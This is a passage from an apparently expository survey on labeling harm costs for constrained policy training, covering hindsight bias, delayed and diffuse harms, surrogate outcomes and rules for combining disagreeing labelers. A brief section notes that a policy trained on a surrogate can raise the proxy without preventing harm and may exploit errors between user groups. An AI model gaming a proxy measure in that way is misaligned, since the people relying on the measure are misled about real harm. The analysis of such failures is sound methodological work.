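It can also be reasonable to change an opinion after a bad outcome. Suppose a reviewer thinks a maneuver's risk of harm is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.20, for an average of 0.105. Harm is 20 times as likely under the higher figure, so after seeing harm the reviewer should be about 95% confident in that figure, and the estimate should rise to 0.19. In the notation above, b is about 0.1 even though the reviewer is unbiased. An experiment can identify bias only when the rater can learn nothing new about the risk from the outcome, as when Aiyer and colleagues stated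 the 8% death rate.

An analyst can also skip the reviewers' estimates and use recorded outcomes directly. This amounts to setting b to 1, so that each case scores 1 or 0. If the log contains every outcome, the average is an unbiased estimate of expected harm, whatever the decision-makers or reviewers could foresee. It is noisy, though, with a standard error over n independent cases of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

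For p = 0.05, the standard error of the rate estimated from recorded outcomes is 2.2 percentage points with 100 cases and 0.7 with 1,000. Reviewers who consistently underestimate the risk by 2 points stay 2 points off however many cases they read, so the recorded outcomes have the smaller typical error beyond about 120 cases.

The outcomes have to be complete, because adding more cases would not correct for injuries the hospital never learned of. Even with complete outcomes, an analyst has to deal with confounding.

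Whether to use hindsight therefore depends on the purpose of the label. It would be unfair to blame a doctor for a clot that nobody could have detected. But cost labels for a constrained policy need to reflect how often treating such patients for pneumonia leads to harm, including harm from undetected clots. If 5% of patients who look the same have a clot, skipping the test carries that risk for all of them. A biased reviewer might assign a high cost to the few who were harmed and excuse the same decision in everyone else.

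### Asking labelers to ignore the outcome

The simplest remedy is to tell labelers to ignore the outcome. In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues asked 52 psychology students and 49 professionals to rate a released murderer's risk of reoffending from 0 to 100. One group read only the case, another also read that the man later committed a violent offense, and a third read the same information but was told to ignore the later offense.

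| Raters | No outcome | Outcome | Outcome and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 78 | 64 |
| Professionals | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The instruction removed about two-thirds of the students' shift. The professionals had no statistically clear shift to remove. But the test used only one case and groups of 13 to 22 people, and van Sassen and colleagues say that earlier research found such warnings ineffective. Experience does not reliably protect against this either. The physicians in Plaum and colleagues' study had worked for almost 14 years on average, and their level of experience did not affect their ratings of care.

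An instruction to set the outcome aside may work better on AI models than on people. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In the four model setups that Jhang formally tested for hindsight bias, models that were told the outcome and instructed to set it aside gave slightly lower estimates than they did without knowing the outcome. Dropping the instruction raised the estimates of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 3.9 percentage points and those of one Gemini 3.8 Flash setup by 0.9. The instruction is easy to include, but the results may not carry over to hospital charts, which are much more complex than short everyday situations.

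Another suggestion is to have reviewers explain how the case could have ended differently. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, this has reduced overconfidence in other fields, but there is little evidence that it improves clinical reasoning.

### Hiding the outcome

Hiding the outcome worked in the Dutch experiment, in that physicians who weren't told how the abdominal pain case ended judged it much like those who were told it ended well. But the researchers had written the cases, so they could hide the outcome by leaving out the last sentence. This is harder with a real chart, because the outcome affects much of the text.

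Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much such text reveals. They gave four language models different versions of 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and asked them to choose from 50 diagnosis categories. The models were right in 25.4% of cases when given a reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival, and in 45.3% when given the patient history from the discharge summary, which staff write after they know the diagnosis. Deleting diagnosis terms from both versions lowered the scores but left the gap at about 20 points. Words such as "melena" (black stools) still pointed to the diagnosis.

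The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV doesn't record what patients told the doctor on arrival, so some details in the discharge summary may have been known then. The test also covered diagnoses, not injuries. Still, blacking out the word "died" is unlikely to hide the outcome from a reviewer who can read the rest of the summary.

A safer method is to remove everything recorded after the decision. This is easy for drug doses, laboratory results and video, but harder for clinical histories. Removing the histories can leave the reviewer with less information than the doctor had. In Zhu and colleagues' reconstruction, the past medical history still came from the discharge summary, because the database had no earlier version.

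An AI labeler may also know the outcome from its training data. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues found that language models often use later knowledge even when the prompt sets an explicit cutoff date. This problem is more likely to matter for a widely reported crash than for a private hospital stay.

Van Sassen and colleagues argue that hiding outcomes from supervisors is neither practical nor desirable in everyday teaching, because bad outcomes prompt useful criticism. A labeling project can get this criticism and still collect scores that the outcome hasn't influenced by asking for the score before revealing the outcome.

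In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), focus groups of doctors discussed a psychiatric case and learned halfway through that it had ended in suicide, homicide or no incident. They kept their preferred treatment plans but reinterpreted the case. After a homicide ending, for example, they emphasized signs of danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. These results are preliminary, come from 10 participants and include no scores, but they are a good reason to record the first judgment before revealing the ending. Asking for a second look afterwards may not help. The Erasmus supervisors, who knew the endings from the start, scored each case again after writing their comments, and their scores did not change.

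### A blinded review protocol

These remedies fit together in one procedure, although none of the experiments above tested them in combination.

1. Choose cases without regard to how they ended, or choose extra harmful cases and record the sampling rates so that the analyst can weight them correctly.
2. Have someone other than the reviewer cut each record at the time of the decision and remove text written later.
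3. Ask the reviewer for the probability of harm and, as a separate question, whether the decision broke a rule. Lock both answers.
4. Reveal the outcome. Ask whether harm occurred, whether the decision contributed to it, and whether the outcome exposed a danger that the first answer missed.
5. Store the answers in separate columns, so that nobody later mistakes a judgment made with hindsight for an estimate of risk at the time.

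A second group of reviewers can rate a random subset of cases with the outcome visible from the start. Comparing their risk estimates with the locked ones shows how much knowing the outcome shifts estimates in that log, separately for good and bad endings. Part of the difference may be legitimate learning, so reviewers should write down which new fact changed their estimate. If the fact reveals a danger that similar cases share, the analyst should raise the risk label for all of them, including the ones that ended well.

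## How can harms that come late or fall on many people be labeled?

A reviewer can judge an outcome only if it has already happened and the record contains it. An infection may appear weeks after a hospital's log ends. A car that brakes for no reason may cause a crash between two drivers behind it, and its own log may not record the crash. In both cases every recorded step looks safe. Analysts can estimate late harm by modeling the delay or by using early signs. When harm is spread over many people, analysts usually have to measure it in whole groups and then divide it up.

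### What a log misses when it closes early

Statisticians call a case censored if observation ends before the event they are waiting for. Suppose that harms follow a decision after an exponential delay, in which many come early and a few come very late, with a mean of m days. The share that appears within a days is

share seen = 1 − e^(−a/m)

If the delay before a harm appears is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, and the log closes 30 days after the decision, then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, of harms appear in time. The log records the other 61% of harmful cases as safe. This assumes every case is followed for the full 30 days. If the decisions are spread evenly over a 30-day log, the share falls to about 21%. Seeing 95% of the harms would take about 180 days from each decision.

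Delay also distorts comparisons between actions. Suppose two treatments each harm 5% of patients, the first after an average of 10 days and the second after an average of 60. Thirty days after treatment, the first has an apparent harm rate of 4.8% and the second 2.0%. A policy limited to a 3% harm rate could then give everyone the second treatment but not the first, although the two are equally harmful.

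Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate but the log out of date. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe this tradeoff in online advertising, where models need fresh data but accurate labels take time. A hospital that waits six months for its labels trains its policy on how doctors worked six months ago.

### Modeling the delay together with the harm

Advertisers have this problem because somebody who clicks on an ad may not buy anything until weeks later. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) introduced a method that carries over directly to harm:

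1. One model gives p, the probability that a case will ever end in harm. A second gives λ, the rate at which harm arrives if it is coming. Both depend on the features of the case.
2. A case in which harm appeared after d days has the likelihood p × λe^(−λd).
3. A case of age a with no harm so far has the likelihood 1 − p + pe^(−λa). The first part, 1 − p, covers cases that will never end in harm, and the rest covers harm still to come.
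4. Training chooses the two models that make the whole log most likely.

The delay model is only a tool for training. As *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains, users of the method then discard it and keep the model of p. For cost labels, though, the delay model has a further use, because together the two models give the chance that a case which looks safe will still turn out harmful:

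pe^(−λa) / (1 − p + pe^(−λa))

Suppose 5% of actions eventually cause harm, with exponentially distributed delays that average 60 days. If an action has caused no visible harm after 30 days, the chance that it still will is 3.1%. After 180 days, the chance is 0.3%. An analyst can record this chance as the cost label instead of zero.

Fitting both models at once is slow. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) instead fits an ordinary model that treats every case without an event as negative, then corrects its estimates, which are too low. For a group of cases of the same age, the correction amounts to dividing the apparent rate by the share of events that have had time to appear. In the example above, dividing 2.0% by 0.39 gives the true rate of 5%.

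Both methods assume that the true rate stays the same over time and that almost every event arrives within a known window, which was 30 days in the advertising data that Safari and colleagues used. Many harms have no such limit, and an analyst can't tell from a short log how many are still to come. Suppose that 5% of cases end in harm after an average of 60 days, or that 10% do after an average of 137 days. About 2.0% of cases show harm by day 30 in both situations, and 1.1% and 1.0% do by day 15. An analyst would need hundreds of recorded harms to tell the two situations apart, although twice as many cases eventually end in harm in the second. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the distribution of delays is already known. In practice, the analyst needs some older cases with a long follow-up.

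The assumption that delays follow an exponential distribution can also fail. It implies that 95% of events arrive within about 4.3 times the median delay. For the "threat" labels in Singh and colleagues' Bluesky data, that would be 47 days, but 95% of the labels actually took up to 59 days to arrive. The "rude" and "intolerant" labels also had longer tails than an exponential distribution allows. These delays are in moderation rather than in harm, but they show how the assumption can leave out late events. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the exponential assumption and predicts real purchases better. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) also avoids a fixed shape, by sorting delays into daily bins with a last bin for anything later.

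These models use ideas from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Its simplest tool, the life table, needs no delay model. Suppose a hospital has followed 600 patients for 90 days and another 400 for 30 days.

| Month after treatment | Still followed and unharmed at the start | Harmed during the month | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
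| 2 | 588 | 7 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 581 | 4 | 0.7% |

The chance of staying unharmed for 90 days is 0.980 × 0.988 × 0.993, or about 0.962, so the harm rate is 3.8%. Counting 31 harms among 1,000 patients would give 3.1%. The table can't be used to estimate harm in the fourth month, and the 3.8% rate depends on the assumption that the 400 patients would have fared like the other 600. That assumption fails if the hospital stopped following them because they seemed to have recovered.

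### Predicting late harm from early signs

Some harms take years, and nobody can wait for even a small sample of them. The alternative is a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction:

1. Find older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. They don't need to show who received the treatment.
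2. Train a model on these records to predict the late outcome from the early measurements and each person's starting characteristics.
3. Apply the model to recent cases, where the treatment is known but the late outcome hasn't happened yet.
4. Compare the average prediction for treated and untreated cases, adjusting for any differences between them before treatment.

The comparison in step 4 has to be free of confounding. The method also needs two less familiar assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so among people with the same early measurements and starting characteristics, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict the late outcome. Comparability means that the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in the old and the new records. We can't test either assumption with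 these records, because neither set contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training program from the 1980s, using a randomized trial that followed people for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers trained the index on 13,725 people from three other places and used it to predict Riverside's nine-year effect from the first six quarters alone. It predicted 6.1 points. The program raised employment by 11.7 points over those six quarters, but the gain later faded, so the early effect alone would have been misleading. With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points, so the result depended on having enough early measurements.

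The standard error of the six-quarter estimate was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year result, but the estimate is this precise only if its assumptions hold. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that a surrogate's narrow error range does not account for possible bias in the surrogate.

A safety analyst can allow for some of that bias. If the part of the effect that bypasses the early measurements is at most c in either direction, and the other assumptions hold, formulas in Athey and colleagues' paper imply that the true effect lies within c of the estimate. The analyst could then count an action with a predicted added harm of 3% and a c of 1% as 4% against the budget. Someone still has to choose c, and the data provide little basis for that choice.

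### When the early sign improves and the patient does not

A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse, as happened in a trial of 3,141 children in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. The children had severe fever and signs of shock, meaning that too little blood was reaching their tissues. Doctors gave two-thirds of them a bolus, a large amount of fluid over a short time, and gave the rest only slow maintenance fluids. *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013) reports that shock had resolved within an hour in 43% of the children in the bolus groups and 32% of those in the control group. But 48-hour mortality was higher in the two bolus groups, at 10.6% and 10.5%, than in the control group, at 7.3%, a relative risk of 1.45 (95% interval 1.13 to 1.86), according to *Management of severe paediatric malaria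 in resource-limited settings*.

An index based on shock would have wrongly predicted lower mortality. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of children die if their shock resolves within an hour and 9.3% die if it doesn't. If shock resolves in 32% of children, overall mortality is about 7.3%, as in the control group. Raising that share to 43% should then lower mortality to about 6.6%.

For shock resolution to be a valid surrogate, children whose shock had resolved would also have to fare equally well with or without a bolus. In the trial, those who had received one were about twice as likely to die, although the interval (0.94 to 4.17) includes 1, meaning no difference. Among children whose shock had not resolved, the risk of death was 67% higher with a bolus. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result because the bolus affected which children's shock resolved.

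The length of the log also matters. Early on, the numbers of deaths were similar with and without the bolus, so a log that ended after an hour would have shown only the treatment's benefits. *Mortality risk over time after early fluid resuscitation in African children* found that the extra risk persisted for up to four days rather than peaking just after the bolus. Still, a 48-hour log would have captured nearly all of the extra deaths, since the gap in mortality was 3.3 percentage points at 48 hours and 3.4 at 28 days.

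The hospitals had no ventilators and the patients were children, so the trial doesn't settle how to treat adults in intensive care. But it is a strong reason to doubt a sepsis policy that looks safe only because lactate or blood pressure improves soon after treatment.

### Surrogates under a trained policy

A surrogate is less reliable for training a policy than for evaluating a single treatment, because training favors any action that improves the surrogate, whether or not it prevents harm. Athey and colleagues give the example of predicting purchases from clicks. Clicks may predict purchases well when the ads are informative, but a clickbait ad raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

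Sigerson and colleagues, who collected the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, describe a similar failure. People who are active after 7 days may tend to be active after 60. A company could raise the 7-day number by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, but that number would then no longer predict the 60-day number.

The experts mostly agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same launch decision. But changes to content quality were one of the exceptions, and these matter most for safety. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the terms that push down low-quality content such as clickbait. After one month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more posts and other items shown to them, but after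 two years they were less active than everyone else. A label based on activity after one month would have counted this change as an improvement, although activity doesn't measure harm.

There is also less evidence about harmful changes than about good ones, because platforms tend to stop tests that are going badly. For learned policies, Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training on a surrogate index led to results similar to training on the true late outcome, but the comparison had little statistical power. Even if average results are similar, errors could cancel between groups of users, and a policy that treats those groups differently could exploit them.

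Recent work tries to rely less on untestable assumptions. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note that data can't establish most formal criteria for a good surrogate, and instead search for the combination of early measurements that best predicts an experiment's final result. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) pools past experiments to estimate late effects. It can do this without surrogates, which only make the estimates more precise. Both methods need past experiments that ran long enough to observe the late outcome.

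### Why single cases don't reveal diffuse harm

A reviewer with unlimited time would still miss some harms. Suppose a change to a social media feed raises each user's chance of a sleepless night from 1% to 1.001%. With a billion users, that adds 10,000 sleepless nights per day. But 1,000 of every 1,001 sleepless nights would have happened anyway, so nobody could tell from one user's record whether the feed was responsible. If reviewers label each case 0, the total labeled harm is 0. Even a randomized experiment would need about 800 million users in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors.

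Other harms fall on people who don't appear in the log. Antibiotics can help one patient and breed resistant bacteria that infect another patient a year later. A cautious robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may push other drivers into risky maneuvers, and a false rumor can harm people who have never used the platform that spread it. Reviewing the original decision more carefully won't reveal these harms, because the evidence is in someone else's record or was never recorded.

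One person's outcome can also depend on decisions about others, which statisticians call interference. Take an invented scale of distress on which

distress = 10 − 1 × (own use) + 3 × (share of friends who use the platform)

where own use is 1 or 0. A teenager who leaves alone loses touch with friends, and distress rises by 1 point. If everybody leaves, it falls from 12 to 10. An experiment that picks individual teenagers at random would find that the platform reduces distress, because friends' use is about the same in both groups. It would correctly measure the effect of one person leaving, but a policy that applies to everyone needs the other number.

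### Randomizing groups instead of people

Researchers can measure the combined effect by randomly assigning whole groups, so that people who influence each other mostly receive the same treatment. The IRL trial, a British study of about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 schools in Bradford, uses this method to test limits on social media. Half of the year groups will get a daily limit and a night-time curfew, and the rest will have no limits, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health* reports that the limit is one hour a day and that whole year groups share the same conditions to capture effects among friends. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, lists anxiety as the main outcome.

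Grouping has a price in precision, because pupils in the same year group resemble each other. With m pupils per group and a correlation r between members of a group, n pupils carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. If three year groups take part in each of the 30 schools, there are about 44 pupils per group. A correlation of only 0.02 would then reduce 4,000 pupils to the equivalent of about 2,100.

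Friendships between year groups can still spread some of the effect to the comparison group. Randomizing whole schools would reduce this spread but leave fewer groups to compare. ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* describes a trial that randomized schools in England and Wales to test an app that rewards pupils for spending less time on social media. Its comparison schools were on a waiting list, which usually rules out a long-term comparison because those schools eventually get the app too.

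For driving, the groups could be towns. Suppose a company introduces its cars in 10 of 20 similar towns, chosen at random, and counts every road injury, including those in crashes that did not involve its cars. If the 10 towns with the cars have 1,036 injuries in a year and the other 10 have 1,000, the difference of 36 would include any harm to third parties. But chance alone produces differences of around 45, so even this trial could not show whether the cars did any harm.

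Surveys and population statistics can cover more people for longer, and they include effects that spread from one person to another. However, other possible causes of harm also change over the same period. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) note in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that a standard measure of young Americans' distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. That trend doesn't show how much of the change came from social media. When the researchers applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own survey data, the results differed from their experimental results in no consistent direction.

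### What happened when people left Facebook and Instagram

The experiment took place before the 2020 US election. Allcott and colleagues randomly chose 27% of the participants and offered them $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers the other five weeks. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

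| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Adjusted for testing 61 outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Reduction in daily use of the app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |

The Facebook result is fairly secure, but the Instagram result misses the researchers' own threshold of 0.05 after the adjustment. Its unadjusted p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.07. Both effects are too small for any reviewer to find in one person's feed. Averaged across the two platforms and three questions, they equal about 4 people in 100 moving up one step on a five-step scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

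The estimates apply to people willing to leave for the money, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study. Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), though Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They also acknowledge that, because they randomized individuals, the experiment can't show what would happen if groups of friends left together.

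### Turning a total into a cost per decision

The simplest way to get a cost for each decision from a group result is to divide:

cost per decision = extra harm in the group / extra decisions in the group

Over five weeks, 37 minutes a day on Facebook comes to about 21.6 hours, so the cost is 0.060/21.6, or about 0.0028 standard deviations per hour. For Instagram, 0.041 over about 12 hours gives about 0.0035. If a user sees 300 posts in an hour, each Facebook post gets a cost label of roughly 0.000009. These labels are tiny, but unlike labels of zero, they add up to the measured total.

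Dividing harm by hours of use assumes that harm grows in proportion to use. If it did, heavy users should gain more from leaving the platform, but Allcott and colleagues found no clear difference between heavier and lighter users. The division also assumes that an additional hour does as much harm as the average hour. A policy that cuts the last ten minutes of a session may prevent more or less harm than an estimate based on the average.

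Another assumption is that people's alternatives to the platform stay the same. Participants who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it there. The cost per hour therefore measures how much worse the platform is than those alternatives.

Equal shares also give the policy nothing to choose between. If every post has the same cost, the only way to stay within the budget is to show fewer posts, even if a small share of them does most of the damage. Separate costs for different kinds of post require several experiments that change the mix in different ways. For each experiment,

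extra harm = Σ (cost of one post of kind k × extra posts of kind k)

and solving for the costs takes at least as many experiments as there are kinds of post. Sigerson and colleagues make the same point about surrogate indices, and add that many organizations have too few long experiments to meet the requirement. An analyst with one experiment could let raters judge how harmful each kind of post is relative to the others, and then scale their scores to match the measured total. The total would then come from evidence, but its division among the posts would depend on the raters' judgment.

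## What should the label be when labelers disagree?

When several people label the same step and disagree, training a constrained policy still requires a cost for that step. The right cost depends on why they disagree. One labeler may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. The record may lack a fact that would settle the case, so labelers guess differently. Or they may know the same facts but differ about what counts as harm. Adding labelers averages out the mistakes, but it can't supply a missing fact or settle a disagreement about what counts as harm.

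### Finding the cause of a disagreement

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's own judgment. Asking the same person twice can reveal this kind of error. Suppose labelers who see the same cases again a month later change 10% of their verdicts, while any two labelers differ on 30% of cases. If slips were the only cause, two labelers would differ on only about 10%. Let d be the share of cases on which two labelers' settled opinions differ. If slips are independent and equally common for everyone, then

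0.30 = 0.10(1 − d) + 0.90d

and d is 0.25. Labelers who remember their first answers will change fewer of them, which makes slips look too rare and d too large.

Real labelers often show this pattern. Klopotowska and colleagues' review team agreed fairly well with its own verdicts from a year earlier but poorly with a second team. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyzes labels for whether one sentence follows from another and finds that annotators' stable individual tendencies explain more of the disagreement than the sentences' difficulty does.

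A stable difference can come from missing knowledge rather than from values. A reviewer who has never heard of a drug interaction will miss it every time. The next test is to give labelers more information and see whether their verdicts converge. If showing them the conversation around a post cuts their disagreement from 30% to 14%, the same formula gives a d of 0.05, so missing context explained 20 of the 25 percentage points. This test would suit the Bluesky replies labeled "rude", which annotators judged without the surrounding conversation.

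Unclear instructions can also produce stable differences if labelers settle on different readings. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes these differences as noise because better guidelines can remove them, and uses "signal" only for disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience. Differences that remain after repeat ratings, added context and clearer definitions are the best candidates for real disagreement about harm.

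### Estimating the truth and the error rates together

If everyone means the same thing by harm, an analyst can do better than a majority vote by giving more weight to accurate labelers. But measuring accuracy seems to require knowing the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records by estimating the two in alternation:

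1. Guess the true label of each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the share of cases that are harmful and each labeler's missed-harm and false-alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to calculate the chance that each case is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting a case with a 70% chance of harm as 0.7 of a harmful case and 0.3 of a safe one, until the numbers stop changing.

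The calculation in step 3 is

chance of harm = πH / (πH + (1 − π)S)

where π is the share of harmful cases, H is the probability of the labelers' verdicts if the case is harmful, and S is their probability if it is safe. The method gets H and S by multiplying the probabilities of the individual verdicts.

Take an invented log of 1,000 steps with three labelers, A, B and C.

| Who said "unsafe" | Steps | Majority vote | Chance of harm, first round | Chance of harm, final |
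|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | unsafe | 97% | 90% |
| A and one other | 120 | unsafe | 72% | 75% |
| B and C | 50 | unsafe | 54% | 10% |
| A only | 90 | safe | 17% | 50% |
| B only or C only | 280 | safe | 9% | 4% |
| Nobody | 410 | safe | 1% | 1% |

The majority vote marks 220 steps as harmful. A misses 23% of them and B and C each miss 27%, so A looks only slightly better. The gap widens as the rounds continue. In the end, A misses 10% of the harmful steps and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, while B and C each miss 50% and have a false-alarm rate of 25%. The method then marks as safe the 50 steps that only B and C called unsafe.

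B says "unsafe" on 42% of the steps that A calls unsafe and 26% of the rest. C says "unsafe" on 33% of the steps that B calls unsafe and 29% of the rest. A's verdicts therefore predict B's much better than B's predict C's, as one would expect if A were the most accurate. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", takes many rounds to converge here.

The method needs labelers to make their mistakes independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. Reviewers who trained together or discussed the case may make the same mistakes, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The method also needs enough labelers, because with only two, many combinations of error rates fit the verdicts equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026),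 which merges the labels of two language models this way, uses 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

The original procedure also often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1 when logs are small, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. If a labeler's estimated false-alarm rate is 0, the other labelers can never outvote that labeler's "unsafe" verdict. Their software avoids such estimates by starting each labeler with the rough equivalent of eight earlier ratings per category, 60% of them correct.

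Some cases are also harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the labeler's ability and β is how easy the case is. A labeler with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 60% when β is 0.2.

All of these versions assume that each case has one true label. If A and B define harm differently, the method treats the difference as a labeling error. In the example, it would give the same answer whether B and C were careless or each judged by their own standard. If B and C shared a standard, they would agree more often, and the method might instead treat their labels as correct and A's as mistakes.

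### The case for keeping the disagreement

Some researchers reject the search for a single true label for what counts as harm. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per case than usual to study how opinions vary. The cases are conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States. In the other, 123 US raters all judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions.

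After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, 33% of the overall verdicts in the second part were "unsafe", 6% were "unsure" and the rest were "safe". The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. On 30% only the expert said "unsafe", and on 4% only the majority did. A cost based on the majority would leave out many dangers the experts saw, though we can't tell from this comparison which side was right.

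Even one rater's verdict depends on an aggregation rule. In DICES, a "yes" to any of the 16 questions makes the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If raters independently gave a wrong "yes" to each question 2% of the time, they would call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from errors.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who builds a classifier choose whose opinions it follows. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. The model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The builder specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the software draws many juries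 of that kind from the pool, predicts their ratings and reports the median result.

On the 0 to 4 scale, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The standard classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which the jury model cut to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 content moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyze had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original pool and changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of labelers affects the classifications, but not that the new labels were better. The model also predicted the jurors' votes, so its errors could misrepresent the people it was supposed to include.

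Counting verdicts also ignores how people use a scale. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied harm ratings from 0 to 4 for AI-generated images, along with the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues had used. For each demographic group, they measured whether a higher score reliably went with a higher chance that the item was unsafe according to a reference, and how well the scores separated unsafe items from safe ones.

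The results for the images depended on what the raters were compared with. When they were compared with experts following written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did, but their higher scores were the least reliable sign of greater severity. When raters were compared with the rest of the crowd, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures, though they had not stood out this way against the experts. An analyst who judged raters by how well they matched the crowd would therefore have given Black raters the least weight, even though their disagreement may reflect real harms the crowd overlooked. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

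### The aggregation rule as a safety decision

Suppose two of five labelers call a step unsafe, an episode has 50 such steps, and the budget is 25.

| Rule | Cost per step | Cost of the episode | Such steps allowed by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| Mean of the verdicts | 0.4 | 20 | 62 |
| Any objection counts | 1 | 50 | 25 |

The verdicts are the same in every row, but a policy that always produced this episode would be well within its budget under the first rule, close to the limit under the second and at twice the limit under the third. Choosing the rule therefore sets the safety standard as much as choosing the budget does.

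Averaging the labels is less neutral than it looks, because a cost of 0.4 could mean that there is a 40% chance somebody gets hurt or that 40% of labelers consider the step harmful. These two quantities can differ widely. Suppose that 5% of steps are harmful and each labeler independently mislabels 10% of harmful steps and 10% of safe ones. If two of five labelers call a step unsafe, the chance that it is harmful is only about 0.6%. Fifty such steps would have a total cost of about 0.3, whereas averaging the labels would give 20.

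The analyst can check whether that is plausible by looking at who objected. If slips caused the split, the two objectors would change from step to step. If the same two people objected all 50 times, they almost certainly either saw something the others did not or hold a different view of harm.

If a single objection is enough to label a step unsafe, the labels become stricter as the number of labelers grows. If each labeler wrongly flags 4% of safe steps and their errors are independent, five labelers would together flag 18% of safe steps, and 100 would flag 98%. A majority vote can be too lenient, because a step is labeled safe even when 49% of labelers see a danger, however serious they think it is.

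Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how the rule for combining ratings affects a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 chatbot responses on five-point scales. The raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained language models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways.

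| Ratings used for training | Change in the model's toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Mean rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

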